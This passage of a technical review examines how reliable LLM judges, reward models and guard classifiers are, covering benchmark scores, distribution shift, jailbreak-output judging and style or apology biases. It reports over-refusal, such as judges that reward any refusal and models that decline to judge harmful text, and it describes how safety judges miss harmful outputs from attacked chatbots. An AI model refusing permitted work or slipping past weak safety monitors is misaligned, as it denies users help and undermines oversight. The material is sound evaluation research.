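Newer models do much better. Norman and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94% if the first and second answers are correct equally often. Small reward models are still well behind. In the comparison by Wang, He and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 73.4% and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 57.5%. These two models were only 1.5 points apart on RewardBench 2. A reward model can therefore score well on one benchmark and close to chance on another, especially when the second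 requires working through difficult problems.

Judging these answers seems to require much the same knowledge as writing them. When Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions themselves, GPT-4o answered 54.6% correctly, close to its 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% at both tasks. GPT-4o's two scores differed more within individual subjects: it judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems, while in coding it solved 74% and judged 60%. Razin's experiment with routes through a network showed that a model can recognise correct answers it can't produce, but the task was chosen because its answers are easy to check. A developer shouldn't expect the same advantage on questions of fact, where the answer may contain nothing to check except the claim itself.

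### What a safety score rewards

The Safety set in RewardBench 2 uses prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a chatbot shouldn't simply carry out. Malik's team gathered answers from models of very different quality, including some with few safeguards. GPT-4o then judged the answers against written criteria for each kind of request, and some of these criteria allow partial refusals. The team checked half the items by hand and left out categories on which people disagree about what a chatbot should do.

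Each finished item has one answer that correctly declines and three that comply. A judge that gave its highest score to any refusal would therefore get nearly every Safety item right without identifying why a request was dangerous. It would also rank "I can't give medical advice" above the paracetamol answer to the parent. Using it as a filter or training target would make a chatbot less useful.

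*RM-Bench* can detect this fault. Its safety section has 284 harmful requests, for which a refusal is the better answer, and 157 that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For the harmless requests, it pairs a helpful answer with a refusal from GPT-4o, which was instructed to be overcautious. A judge that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, or 64% overall.

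The better reward models clearly weren't doing that. To score 95.7% overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B must have chosen the helpful answer for at least 88% of the harmless requests, even if it made no mistakes on the harmful ones. Still, the two abilities can come apart. Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a reward model after changing the weight of each training pair, to reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted answers. These are its results on the version of the test in which the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, along with its average on RewardBench 2:

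| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, should refuse | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| Harmless requests, should answer | 96.3% | 52.2% |
| RewardBench 2 average | 77.4 | 76.0 |

After retraining, the judge was barely better than chance at judging whether these harmless requests should be answered, but its RewardBench 2 average had dropped by only 1.4 points. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs. In these pairs, a refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long, so they were reweighted as examples of length bias. Restoring their normal weight cut the drop in the judge's score on harmless requests from 44 points to 13. The judge had evidently learned when a refusal is unhelpful from a small share of the training data.

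Safety scores from different benchmarks can also differ widely for the same model. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two 7B models as prompted judges in *RM-OPD*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85.1 on the safety section of RM-Bench and 69.8 on that of RewardBench 2. Converting the RM-Bench score from a choice between two answers to a choice among four gives about 66, so the format alone could explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.3 on RM-Bench and 32.7 on RewardBench 2, well below the roughly 55 that the same conversion predicts. Something about the questions or answers in RewardBench 2 must have been particularly hard for it. A developer who saw only the RM-Bench scores would have thought the two models fairly similar.

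### Relevance of answers and sources

For the Focus set, Malik's team had a language model alter each prompt slightly and then collected answers to the altered version. If the model changed the parent's question to ask how to measure a fever, it could well produce the thermometer answer, which is sensible in itself but doesn't help with the original question. The team grouped three such answers with one written for the original prompt.

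The labels come from how the answers were constructed, so they don't depend on a model's opinion of each answer. The team checked the method by hand but not every item, so an altered prompt might occasionally produce an answer that also suits the original. The best judges' scores above 95 suggest that this is rare. They also suggest that the task is fairly easy for a good reward model, since an answer to a different question is often on a noticeably different topic. An answer that discusses fever but not the treatment could be harder to spot.

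Judging whether a cited source is relevant was harder. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) produced a long report on 25 subjects with 624 pairs of claims and cited sources. They introduced faults into about 60% of the claims, such as wrong dates or citations of unrelated pages. Eight prompted judges then decided whether each source was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim. For example, a calculus textbook that defines the Taylor series as infinite is relevant to the claim that the series is a finite sum, but doesn't support it.

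Leung's team mainly report F1, which combines precision with the share of good items that a judge accepts, where "good" means that the source is relevant or supports the claim.

| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
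| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

All eight judges had a higher kappa on support than on relevance, although most had a much higher F1 on relevance. F1 favours relevance here because 79.3% of the sources were relevant, while only 18.4% of the claims had support. A judge that accepted every source would have a relevance F1 of 0.885. Only the top two judges beat that, and GPT-5.4-mini barely did. Accepting every claim would give a low F1 on support. Kappa is a fairer comparison, since the rarer label made up about a fifth of the items for both relevance and support.

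Every judge was too strict about relevance, accepting between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources. The instructions probably contributed, because they told judges to consider whether a source provided "supporting information" for the claim, which mixes relevance with support. A judge that followed this literally could reject the calculus textbook as irrelevant because it contradicted the claim. The judges' main problem with support was also excessive strictness. They rejected at least 86% of the claims containing even the subtlest kinds of error, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims.

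The labels have some weaknesses. Six language models voted on every item before a human reviewer checked it, and the reviewer appears to have seen their votes. Two of those models were also among the eight judges tested, and both did well: GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on support. On the items where the six models had disagreed and the reviewer had to decide, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on support fell to 0.672, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.780. All the items also came from one report with deliberately planted faults. The results are a good reason to test how strict a judge is before using it, but they are weak evidence for choosing between these models.

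### Whether a high score predicts a useful judge

RewardBench 2 seems to predict fairly well how good a judge is at selecting the best of several drafts. Malik and colleagues used a small chatbot to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. They then used 113 reward models to score the answers, and measured the quality of each model's top-scoring choices. That quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores. It correlated most strongly with the factuality scores, which is some evidence that the labels capture more than the judgements of two models.

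The 0.87 correlation comes from reward models with a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. It will be less useful for choosing between two good judges whose scores differ by one point. None of the seven tests measured safety, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge with a high Safety score will select safer answers.

A ranking score also doesn't show whether a judge can identify its doubtful choices. Wang, He and colleagues built a reward model that draws many possible scores for each answer, so a choice between two answers is uncertain when their scores overlap. On the RMB benchmark, excluding the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain choices raised the model's accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness, which still left more than a fifth of the harmlessness verdicts wrong.

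It is harder to predict how well a judge will work as a training target. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the RMB study found only a weak correlation between accuracy on pairs and the quality of the models developers went on to train. *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and later results, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but this comparison rests on only four reward models across several kinds of task. The reported p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, imply about twelve data points, too few to rule out that the true correlation is zero or that the two benchmarks are equally good.

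The training experiment by Wang, He and colleagues shows how a single benchmark can mislead. They used three reward models to train the same chatbot, which began with a score of 59.4 on MT-Bench:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average across five benchmarks | Chatbot's MT-Bench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| DRM-Multi | 65.6 | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 64.3 | 73.6 |

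Of the three reward models, ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score but produced the weakest chatbot. An average across several benchmarks ranked the three models in the same order as the quality of their chatbots. Three models are too few to prove that an average works better in general, but using several benchmarks is a sensible precaution.

Malik's team ran a larger version of this experiment, using 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chatbot that had not yet had any preference training. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The reward models with the lowest scores on RewardBench 2 produced worse chatbots, but above a modest level, a higher score made little difference. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced chatbots that averaged about 60 on the nine tests.

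Whether developers had built the reward model and the chatbot from the same series of models mattered much more. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and they often failed to improve the Tulu chatbot. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but their later training differs. Results also suffered when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the chatbot. The experiment doesn't establish why, and it involved only one starting chatbot. One plausible reason is that a reward model is more reliable on answers like those it learned from, and training keeps producing new answers in the chatbot's own style.

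Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

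## Tests on unfamiliar data: what a fine-tuned judge does outside its training set

A fine-tuned judge usually does best on questions, answers and instructions that resemble its training set. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the judge later assesses. Under such a shift, accuracy that was high in validation can fall sharply, in some safety tests almost to the level of guessing.

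### A judge built for 817 questions

GPT-judge is an early example of a fine-tuned judge of truthfulness. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions from people and models, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Checking the answers by hand was expensive, so they fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to label answers as true or false. Its training set contained about 22,400 labelled answers, including 6,900 that the researchers had written as references. Language models had generated the rest.

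The test on unfamiliar answers used several versions of the judge, each trained without answers from one family of models and then tested on that family. For the largest model in each family, the judge matched the human label on 91–96% of answers. It did worse when the style of the answers changed, with 79.8% accuracy on long answers from GPT-3.

The judge also matched the human label on 89.5% of answers written by a person, but 94% of those answers were true, so a judge that called everything true would have scored higher. The errors may come from qualifications and extra detail, which are common in careful medical advice. The researchers note that the judge often misjudged answers with either one. For example, it rejected a correct answer explaining that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in a fictional tale.

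In all these tests, the judge assessed new answers to questions it had already seen, because it always trained on the full set of 817. The researchers say it didn't need to generalise to new questions. It could therefore do well by learning facts specific to these questions, such as that knuckle-cracking is harmless, which wouldn't help it check a claim about aspirin.

OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind GPT-judge by February 2024. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released two open replacements built on Llama 2 7B, one to judge whether an answer is truthful and one to judge how informative it is. In the documentation, Ai2 recommends them only for the original questions and warns that they may fail on new prompts, so a developer who uses one of them to check a health chatbot can't rely on the 91–96% figure.

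### Four judges on each other's tests

In *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges from 2023 on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The first two columns below give accuracy on pairs, and the last gives the correlation between a judge's grades and the reference grades.

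| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 79.0% | 68.2% | 0.65 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.2% | 72.3% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 85.3% | 74.1% | 0.74 |

Prometheus did better than GPT-4 on Prometheus's own grading test, even though GPT-4 had supplied the reference grades. But it judged fewer than half of PandaLM's pairs correctly. Auto-J performed best across the three tests and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own pairs. Training on human labels for both grading and pairwise comparison may have helped Auto-J, though it is also a larger model than PandaLM.

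The fine-tuned judges also did poorly when Huang's team asked about one quality at a time. On a test of whether replies in a dialogue contained made-up facts, GPT-4 was right 84.5% of the time, Auto-J 63.1% and Prometheus 51.0%. When picking the safer of two answers, GPT-4 made no mistakes, while JudgeLM scored 82.5% and PandaLM 57.0%.

Telling the judges which quality to assess often made no difference. Auto-J scored 63.1% on the dialogues when its prompt asked about made-up facts and 64.5% with its ordinary prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that such judges have lost the general ability to follow instructions, but their own result for Auto-J on the safety pairs doesn't fit this. It scored 71.8% with its ordinary prompt and 86.9% with one that asked about safety, so it must have made some use of the instruction.

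The worst results came from LLMBar, which includes pairs where the wrong answer looks more polished than the right one. JudgeLM scored between 23% and 47% on the four sets of these pairs, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. A judge that chose at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie would score 33%, and JudgeLM fell below that on three of the four sets. JudgeLM seems to have learned to treat polish as a sign of quality.

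To find out what the judges were learning, Huang's team trained three models on the same data: a 7B language model that wrote its verdict as text, the same model with a simple classification layer in place of its text output, and DeBERTa, a much older kind of model about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's pairs, they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively. Their verdicts resembled each other's far more than they resembled GPT-4's.

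Huang and colleagues therefore describe a fine-tuned judge as a "task-specific classifier". The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass these tests without the wider abilities of a large language model, but weaker evidence that the large models lost those abilities, since they may have abilities the tests don't require. DeBERTa did much worse than the others on Auto-J's data, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it to process in full.

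The four judges are now old, and the gap with GPT-4 partly reflects their small size. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, the version of the paper published in 2025, still concludes that fine-tuned judges can surpass GPT-4 on familiar data but are not a general substitute for it.

### Newer answers, older answers and new questions

Moving a judge from one test set to another changes the questions, the answers, the format and the source of the labels at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the answers and the questions separately in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

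The researchers used questions with known answers, mostly olympiad-style mathematics, and sorted nine language models into two groups. The weaker, generally older models solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems, and the stronger, generally newer ones solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The researchers then fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods for each, on pairs from either the weaker or the stronger group. A judge received credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer both when that answer came first and when it came second.

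| What they compared | Result on mathematics |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on weaker models' answers, tested on stronger models' answers instead of weaker ones' | Less accurate in all nine combinations of model and method |
| On stronger models' answers, a judge trained on such answers and one trained on weaker ones | The first was more accurate in all nine, by up to 7.6 points |
| On weaker models' answers, the same two judges | About equal, with some small losses and some gains |
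| Each judge on questions absent from its training set and on new answers to questions it had trained on | Less accurate on the absent questions in nearly all cases |

Difficulty alone can't explain both results. The first row could mean that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, but judges trained on stronger models' answers did worse on the weaker models' answers in all but one case. The second row is the cleanest measure of the shift because it compares both judges on the same test.

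An old judge gets worse as chatbots improve, but a judge trained on current answers can usually replace it without much harm to evaluations of older chatbots. The 7.6-point gain came from the largest judge, a 24B Mistral model trained with DPO. An 8B model from the same company gained 4.3 points.

Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time they need to judge stronger models. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on weaker models' answers and trained them further on stronger models' answers. Two of the three then judged the stronger models' answers almost as well as freshly trained judges did. They tested this only with DPO and only on mathematics.

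The experiment also simplifies how chatbots change. The stronger group includes models of up to 70B parameters and the weaker group stops at 9B, so the groups differ in size as well as age. All nine models are far behind the best chatbots of late 2026. The study shows that a shift in answers can lower a judge's score by several points, but a developer can't use it to predict the drop for a particular new chatbot.

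The result on new questions is more worrying because developers can easily miss the problem. Labelled datasets often contain several answers to each question. If a developer splits the answers at random into a training set and a test set, the same questions end up in both, and the test score will overstate how well the judge handles questions it hasn't seen. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same set avoids this. Singh's team suggest training judges on the questions they are likely to assess, which is sensible for a fixed exam but doesn't help much with a health chatbot, whose users keep asking new questions.

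### Guard models on harms outside their categories

Guard models learn their categories of harm in training, so a developer with a different concern might try to add it through the prompt. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested how well this works. One person labelled all 534 of their items, which covered eight tasks, including spotting harmful advice, personal information and text that could damage a company's brand.

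Their main test used 37 general-purpose models as prompted judges. They also tested five specialised judges: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian, two sizes of ShieldGemma, and Prometheus 2, a later version of the judge in Huang's study. They compared these with Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model about the same size as most of them, and gave it only basic instructions.

Each of the five specialised judges did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B. ShieldGemma's results were close to random guessing, and Llama Guard 3 did particularly badly on brand damage. Granite 3 Guardian did best of the five, and it beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories that matched its intended use.

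Part of the deficit may come from format. The guard models normally answer with fixed labels, and Prometheus 2 may have done worse because the researchers asked it for a yes-or-no verdict and often gave it no reference answer. The guard models also weren't trained to find brand damage, so missing it isn't a defect. But a developer who adds "flag careless medical advice" to a guard model's prompt would face the same problems, and can't assume that the model will apply the new rule.

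GPT-4o was the best prompted judge, with an F1 of 0.96 out of 1. That is high for a model that was nearly two years old when the study appeared, but the score is probably a little too high. Biskupski and Kleber had picked the finalists using part of the same data, and some tasks were very small, with only 34 items for attacks on a chatbot's safeguards. The labels were also split roughly evenly between good and bad, unlike in most real use.

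Some general-purpose models had a different weakness in that they did not always return a verdict. Llama 3.3 70B occasionally refused to judge harmful text, and content filters blocked so many inputs to OpenAI's reasoning models that the researchers had to leave those models out. A developer has to decide how to handle missing verdicts, because counting them as passes would let through the answers that triggered the refusals.

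Biskupski and Kleber also had six models review their own verdicts and explanations to correct mistakes, which might help on unfamiliar tasks without new labels. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after the review. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost the most, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1. The researchers cite earlier work in which language models often made their answers worse when they reviewed them without outside information. All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but a review with no new information is a doubtful safeguard.

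### Near-chance accuracy on chatbots under attack

GPT-4o's good results came mostly from judging ordinary, readable answers. Safety researchers also use judges to measure how well attacks work, meaning attempts to get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. An attack can produce strange or garbled text, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges assess such text very poorly.

The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automatically searching through many altered prompts. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and paid annotators to rate the rest. They reviewed 90 of the paid annotators' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

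They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the classifier from HarmBench, the safety test that supplied the requests. The 2,746 outputs included equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' overall accuracies included 51%, 54% and 59%.

The judges would have been unreliable at any threshold. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. JailJudge's AUROC on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

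These figures cover only outputs that another fine-tuned judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because it would have been too expensive to have people label every output. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge would pass, along with any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed, so the figures don't mean that judges are wrong about half of everything an attacked chatbot writes.

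The earlier example of two judges with overlapping errors shows how much this selection can matter. Each judged 93.5% of the 1,000 health answers correctly. But when the second judge is tested only on the 125 answers that the first one flagged, it catches all 80 unsafe answers and passes just 13 of the 45 safe ones. Its accuracy is 64% if safe and unsafe answers get equal weight, as in the balanced set. A judge that is accurate overall can therefore look poor in this kind of test, because the test concentrates on the first judge's mistakes.

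The paper also appears to swap two percentages. It gives the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. If the counts are right, annotators judged almost four in five of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless. Annotators rated whether the chatbot was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never have worked, and they counted partial compliance as harmful. A judge with a narrower definition of harm would therefore disagree with them even if it read the outputs correctly.

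Even with these limits, the study is serious evidence against a common way of measuring attacks. Researchers often count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its outputs, so the chance of a false success grows with each attempt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, an attack that produces 100 independent harmless outputs has a 63% chance of counting as a success. One method in the study could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the study's main example, that method ranked as the most successful attack by the judge's raw verdicts, but the least successful after the researchers multiplied the success rates by the judge's precision. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the corrected rates could be too low.

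Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because their errors overlapped. On some kinds of request, the four judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. When three of them misjudged an output, the fourth usually did too. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on such outputs.

The researchers also released a set of the 41 kinds of request on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. Comparisons between attacks should be less noisy on this set, but the judges themselves are no better, and the set leaves out the harms they are worst at recognising.

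### How new training can damage an old skill

In the studies so far, the judge stayed the same and the data changed. Updating a judge can also make it worse at something it used to do well, as *VERA* showed in October 2026. Its researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on JudgeLM's data and then updated them with 31,340 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in five batches. Their method gives extra weight to verdicts that seem unreliable and retrains the judge on some earlier examples, so that it doesn't forget them. These are the results for the 8B judge:

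| Test | Before the Arena updates | After |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| LLMBar, polished wrong answers | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 76.9% | 84.5% |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 81.4% | 50.4% |
| RewardBench 2, average of all six groups | 66.9% | 65.2% |

The 14B judge's Safety score also fell, from 81.1% to 57.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so both judges still had some ability to recognise the safe answer, but the 8B judge had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its average fell by less than two points because improvements elsewhere nearly offset the drop in Safety.

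The drop was concentrated on questions where the right answer was a refusal. Most of it seems to depend on how the new method used the Arena votes, because Safety fell only to 76.1% and 75.3% when the researchers trained the same judges on Arena preferences with ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest that repeated training on difficult ties may be responsible, but they didn't test this. The votes themselves may explain some of the drop, since people who ask a chatbot for something may dislike being refused.

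They repaired much of the damage by briefly training the judges on 900 pairs made from 300 RewardBench 2 items. They used the new method to choose these items, after setting aside 40% of the benchmark for testing. On the 180 Safety items in the test portion, the 8B judge's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 86.9% and the 14B judge's from 54.0% to 78.6%. Accuracy on MT-Bench fell by 1.2 and 2.0 points, respectively. Training on randomly chosen items worked nearly as well, raising Safety accuracy to 80.6% and 72.1%. With only 180 test items and one training run per judge, the difference between the two ways of choosing items could be due to chance.

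The repair used items from the same benchmark as the test, so it shows that the skill was easy to restore for questions of this kind, but not that the judges became safe to use on other kinds. A developer who never tested safety after the update would have had no reason to attempt a repair.

On MT-Bench, the *VERA* judges' stated confidence was nearly useless for identifying their wrong verdicts. After fine-tuning, its AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was about 0.53, so a right verdict came with higher confidence than a wrong one only slightly more than half the time. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.60 for the larger.

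The probability that the judge assigned to its verdict was more useful, with an AUROC of about 0.73. For judges that were already fine-tuned, the researchers' own signal, computed from the network's internal activity, was no better. But the probability was less dependable on other tests. For the 8B judge, its AUROC was 0.80 on RewardBench 2, 0.62 on JudgeBench and 0.58 on LLMBar. Labelled examples from LLMBar raised the internal signal's AUROC on that test to 0.75, but the researchers chose the best part of the network using the same data, which probably inflates the result.

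Huang's team had found a related signal in 2024. They measured how much fine-tuning had increased a judge's certainty on each test item, and kept the half with the largest increases. JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of this half of PandaLM's pairs, compared with 67.5% of a random half. A developer could use this signal to decide which verdicts to send to a person, but about a fifth of the verdicts in the selected half were still wrong.

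### Cheaper, and better within their domain

Still, nobody has to use a fine-tuned judge outside its domain. Singh and colleagues say developers often prefer fine-tuned judges because the judges outperform large prompted models despite being smaller, and are less prone to common biases. Prometheus's lead over GPT-4 on its own grading test supports this, as does Granite 3 Guardian's performance on the harms it was built to detect.

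*VERA* has some of the best evidence for the reply. Its researchers had about 65,000 human-checked examples from a private auditing task, in which a judge sorts cases into critical and non-critical. The best prompted setup, which called the 8B model several times per case and gave it labelled examples, was right 66.0% of the time. Fine-tuning the same model raised this to 86.3%. The fine-tuned judge also took about 0.24 seconds per case, compared with 14 seconds for a single prompted call. The researchers measured the two times differently, so the exact ratio means little, but the fine-tuned judge only had to produce a one-word verdict and was clearly much faster.

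The same task also shows how a domain can change over time. The fine-tuned 8B judge caught 85.8% of critical cases from an earlier period but only 65.7% of later ones. How common critical cases were had also changed, but that alone wouldn't affect the share a judge catches, so the cases themselves must have been different in some way. Judging from the percentages, the later set had only 99 critical cases, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, too small to explain the drop. Regular updates with the *VERA* method raised the figure to 72.7%.

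A fine-tuned judge can be reliable within its domain, but that domain is narrower than safety or truthfulness in general. It also depends on the kinds of question in the training set, the chatbots that wrote the answers, the format of the verdict and the definition of harm. For a narrow, high-volume task with thousands of human labels, a fine-tuned judge is probably the best choice, provided the developer keeps labelling new cases. A team launching a health chatbot would have few labels at first, so it would do better to start with a strong prompted judge, check it on its own users' questions, and fine-tune a smaller one when it has enough labelled answers to hold some questions back for testing.

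## Controlled experiments: the same answer with changed style, context or rules

When a judge does badly on new data, the cause could be the questions, the style of the answers, the definition of harm or something else. Controlled experiments can separate these causes. Researchers hold the relevant content fixed, change one thing, and count how many verdicts change. They often need few new labels, because they can say in advance whether the change should matter:

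| Change | Should a verdict on safety change? |
|---|---|
| Someone rewrites the answer as a story, or translates it | No |
| The two answers swap places | No |
| The developer rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning | No |
| "Paracetamol" becomes "aspirin" in the answer to the parent | Yes |
| The judge learns what an unfamiliar slang word means | Yes, if the meaning makes harmless-looking text harmful, or the reverse |
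| The developer changes the definition of "unsafe" | Yes, for the answers that the new definition treats differently |

A judge needs to pass both kinds of test. The judges in the earlier overclaiming experiment did not, because they ignored most of the edits that mattered.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) repeated identical safety comparisons with 11 judges, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. So if a similar judge changes 5% of its verdicts after an answer is edited, the edit may have had no effect.

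### Stories and apologies

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of an answer affects guard models and similar safety classifiers. They took 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as news and as a story. An annotator who was not shown the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers. The new labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the answers looked to people.

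The story style had the largest effect on the judges:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, of 50 (original → story) | Harmless answers flagged, of 50 (original → story) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

The paper's headline shift of 0.24 is the rise in the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it passes, from 0.12 to 0.36. Overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because the classifier also raised fewer false alarms. ShieldGemma and WildGuard also missed more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms. The story style seems to have made all three judges less likely to flag any answer, harmful or not. The increase for the HarmBench classifier is too large to be chance, but WildGuard's five extra misses could be. Bullet points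 slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied apologies, a cue more specific to safety. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge could learn to associate apologies with safe answers, even though adding an apology to an answer that promotes a conspiracy theory does not make it safer. To test this, the researchers put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of otherwise unchanged answers.

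Each judge first compared an answer with an apologetic copy of it. The right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer, which is the source of the paper's "up to 98%" shift. GPT-4o favoured the apologetic copy by a net 83 points out of 100, Command R favoured the original by 49, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

The two answers in this test differ only in the apology, so a judge that rarely calls a tie can only choose between them on that basis. The researchers therefore ran a more realistic test, comparing answers from two chatbots before and after adding the apology to every answer from one of them. This changed that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The 98% figure shows that the bias exists, but the 15-point change is a better guide to how much it could distort a comparison. Even that is close to a worst case, because few chatbots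 would apologise before every answer.

A comparison with human labels can miss this bias. If 80% of the safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges agreed with the majority of three annotators on 62–71% of pairs, but the judges with higher agreement weren't reliably more resistant to irrelevant cues.

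These experiments don't measure how often such changes occur in real use, and the damage depends on that frequency. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's unsafe answers read like stories. If the judge's sensitivity to those answers falls by 24 percentage points and it treats the rest as before, its overall sensitivity falls by 1.2 points. In an app for writing fiction, it might fall by nearly 24. A developer needs to sample the app's own answers to find out how common each style is.

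### Order, length and formatting

Answer order had a larger effect than the apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic test. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer, which changed win rates by 29 points. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. Length had little effect, and win rates moved by less than 2.5 points when a model made answers longer without changing their meaning. Several judges rated answers as slightly less safe when they included a fake citation, which lowered win rates by up to 8 points.

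Other results on length look much worse, but they aren't directly comparable with changes in win rate. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice in 36.6% of cases when they altered an answer's length, and in 39.4% when they recast answers as comprehensive lists. These reversal rates include changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in a win rate. If 20% of verdicts move towards the longer answer and 17% move away from it, 37% have changed but the win rate has moved by only 3 points. The study also looked at general preferences rather than safety, and its features are likely to mislead judges more than most because they were found using 1,830 cases in which models had disagreed with unanimous human raters.

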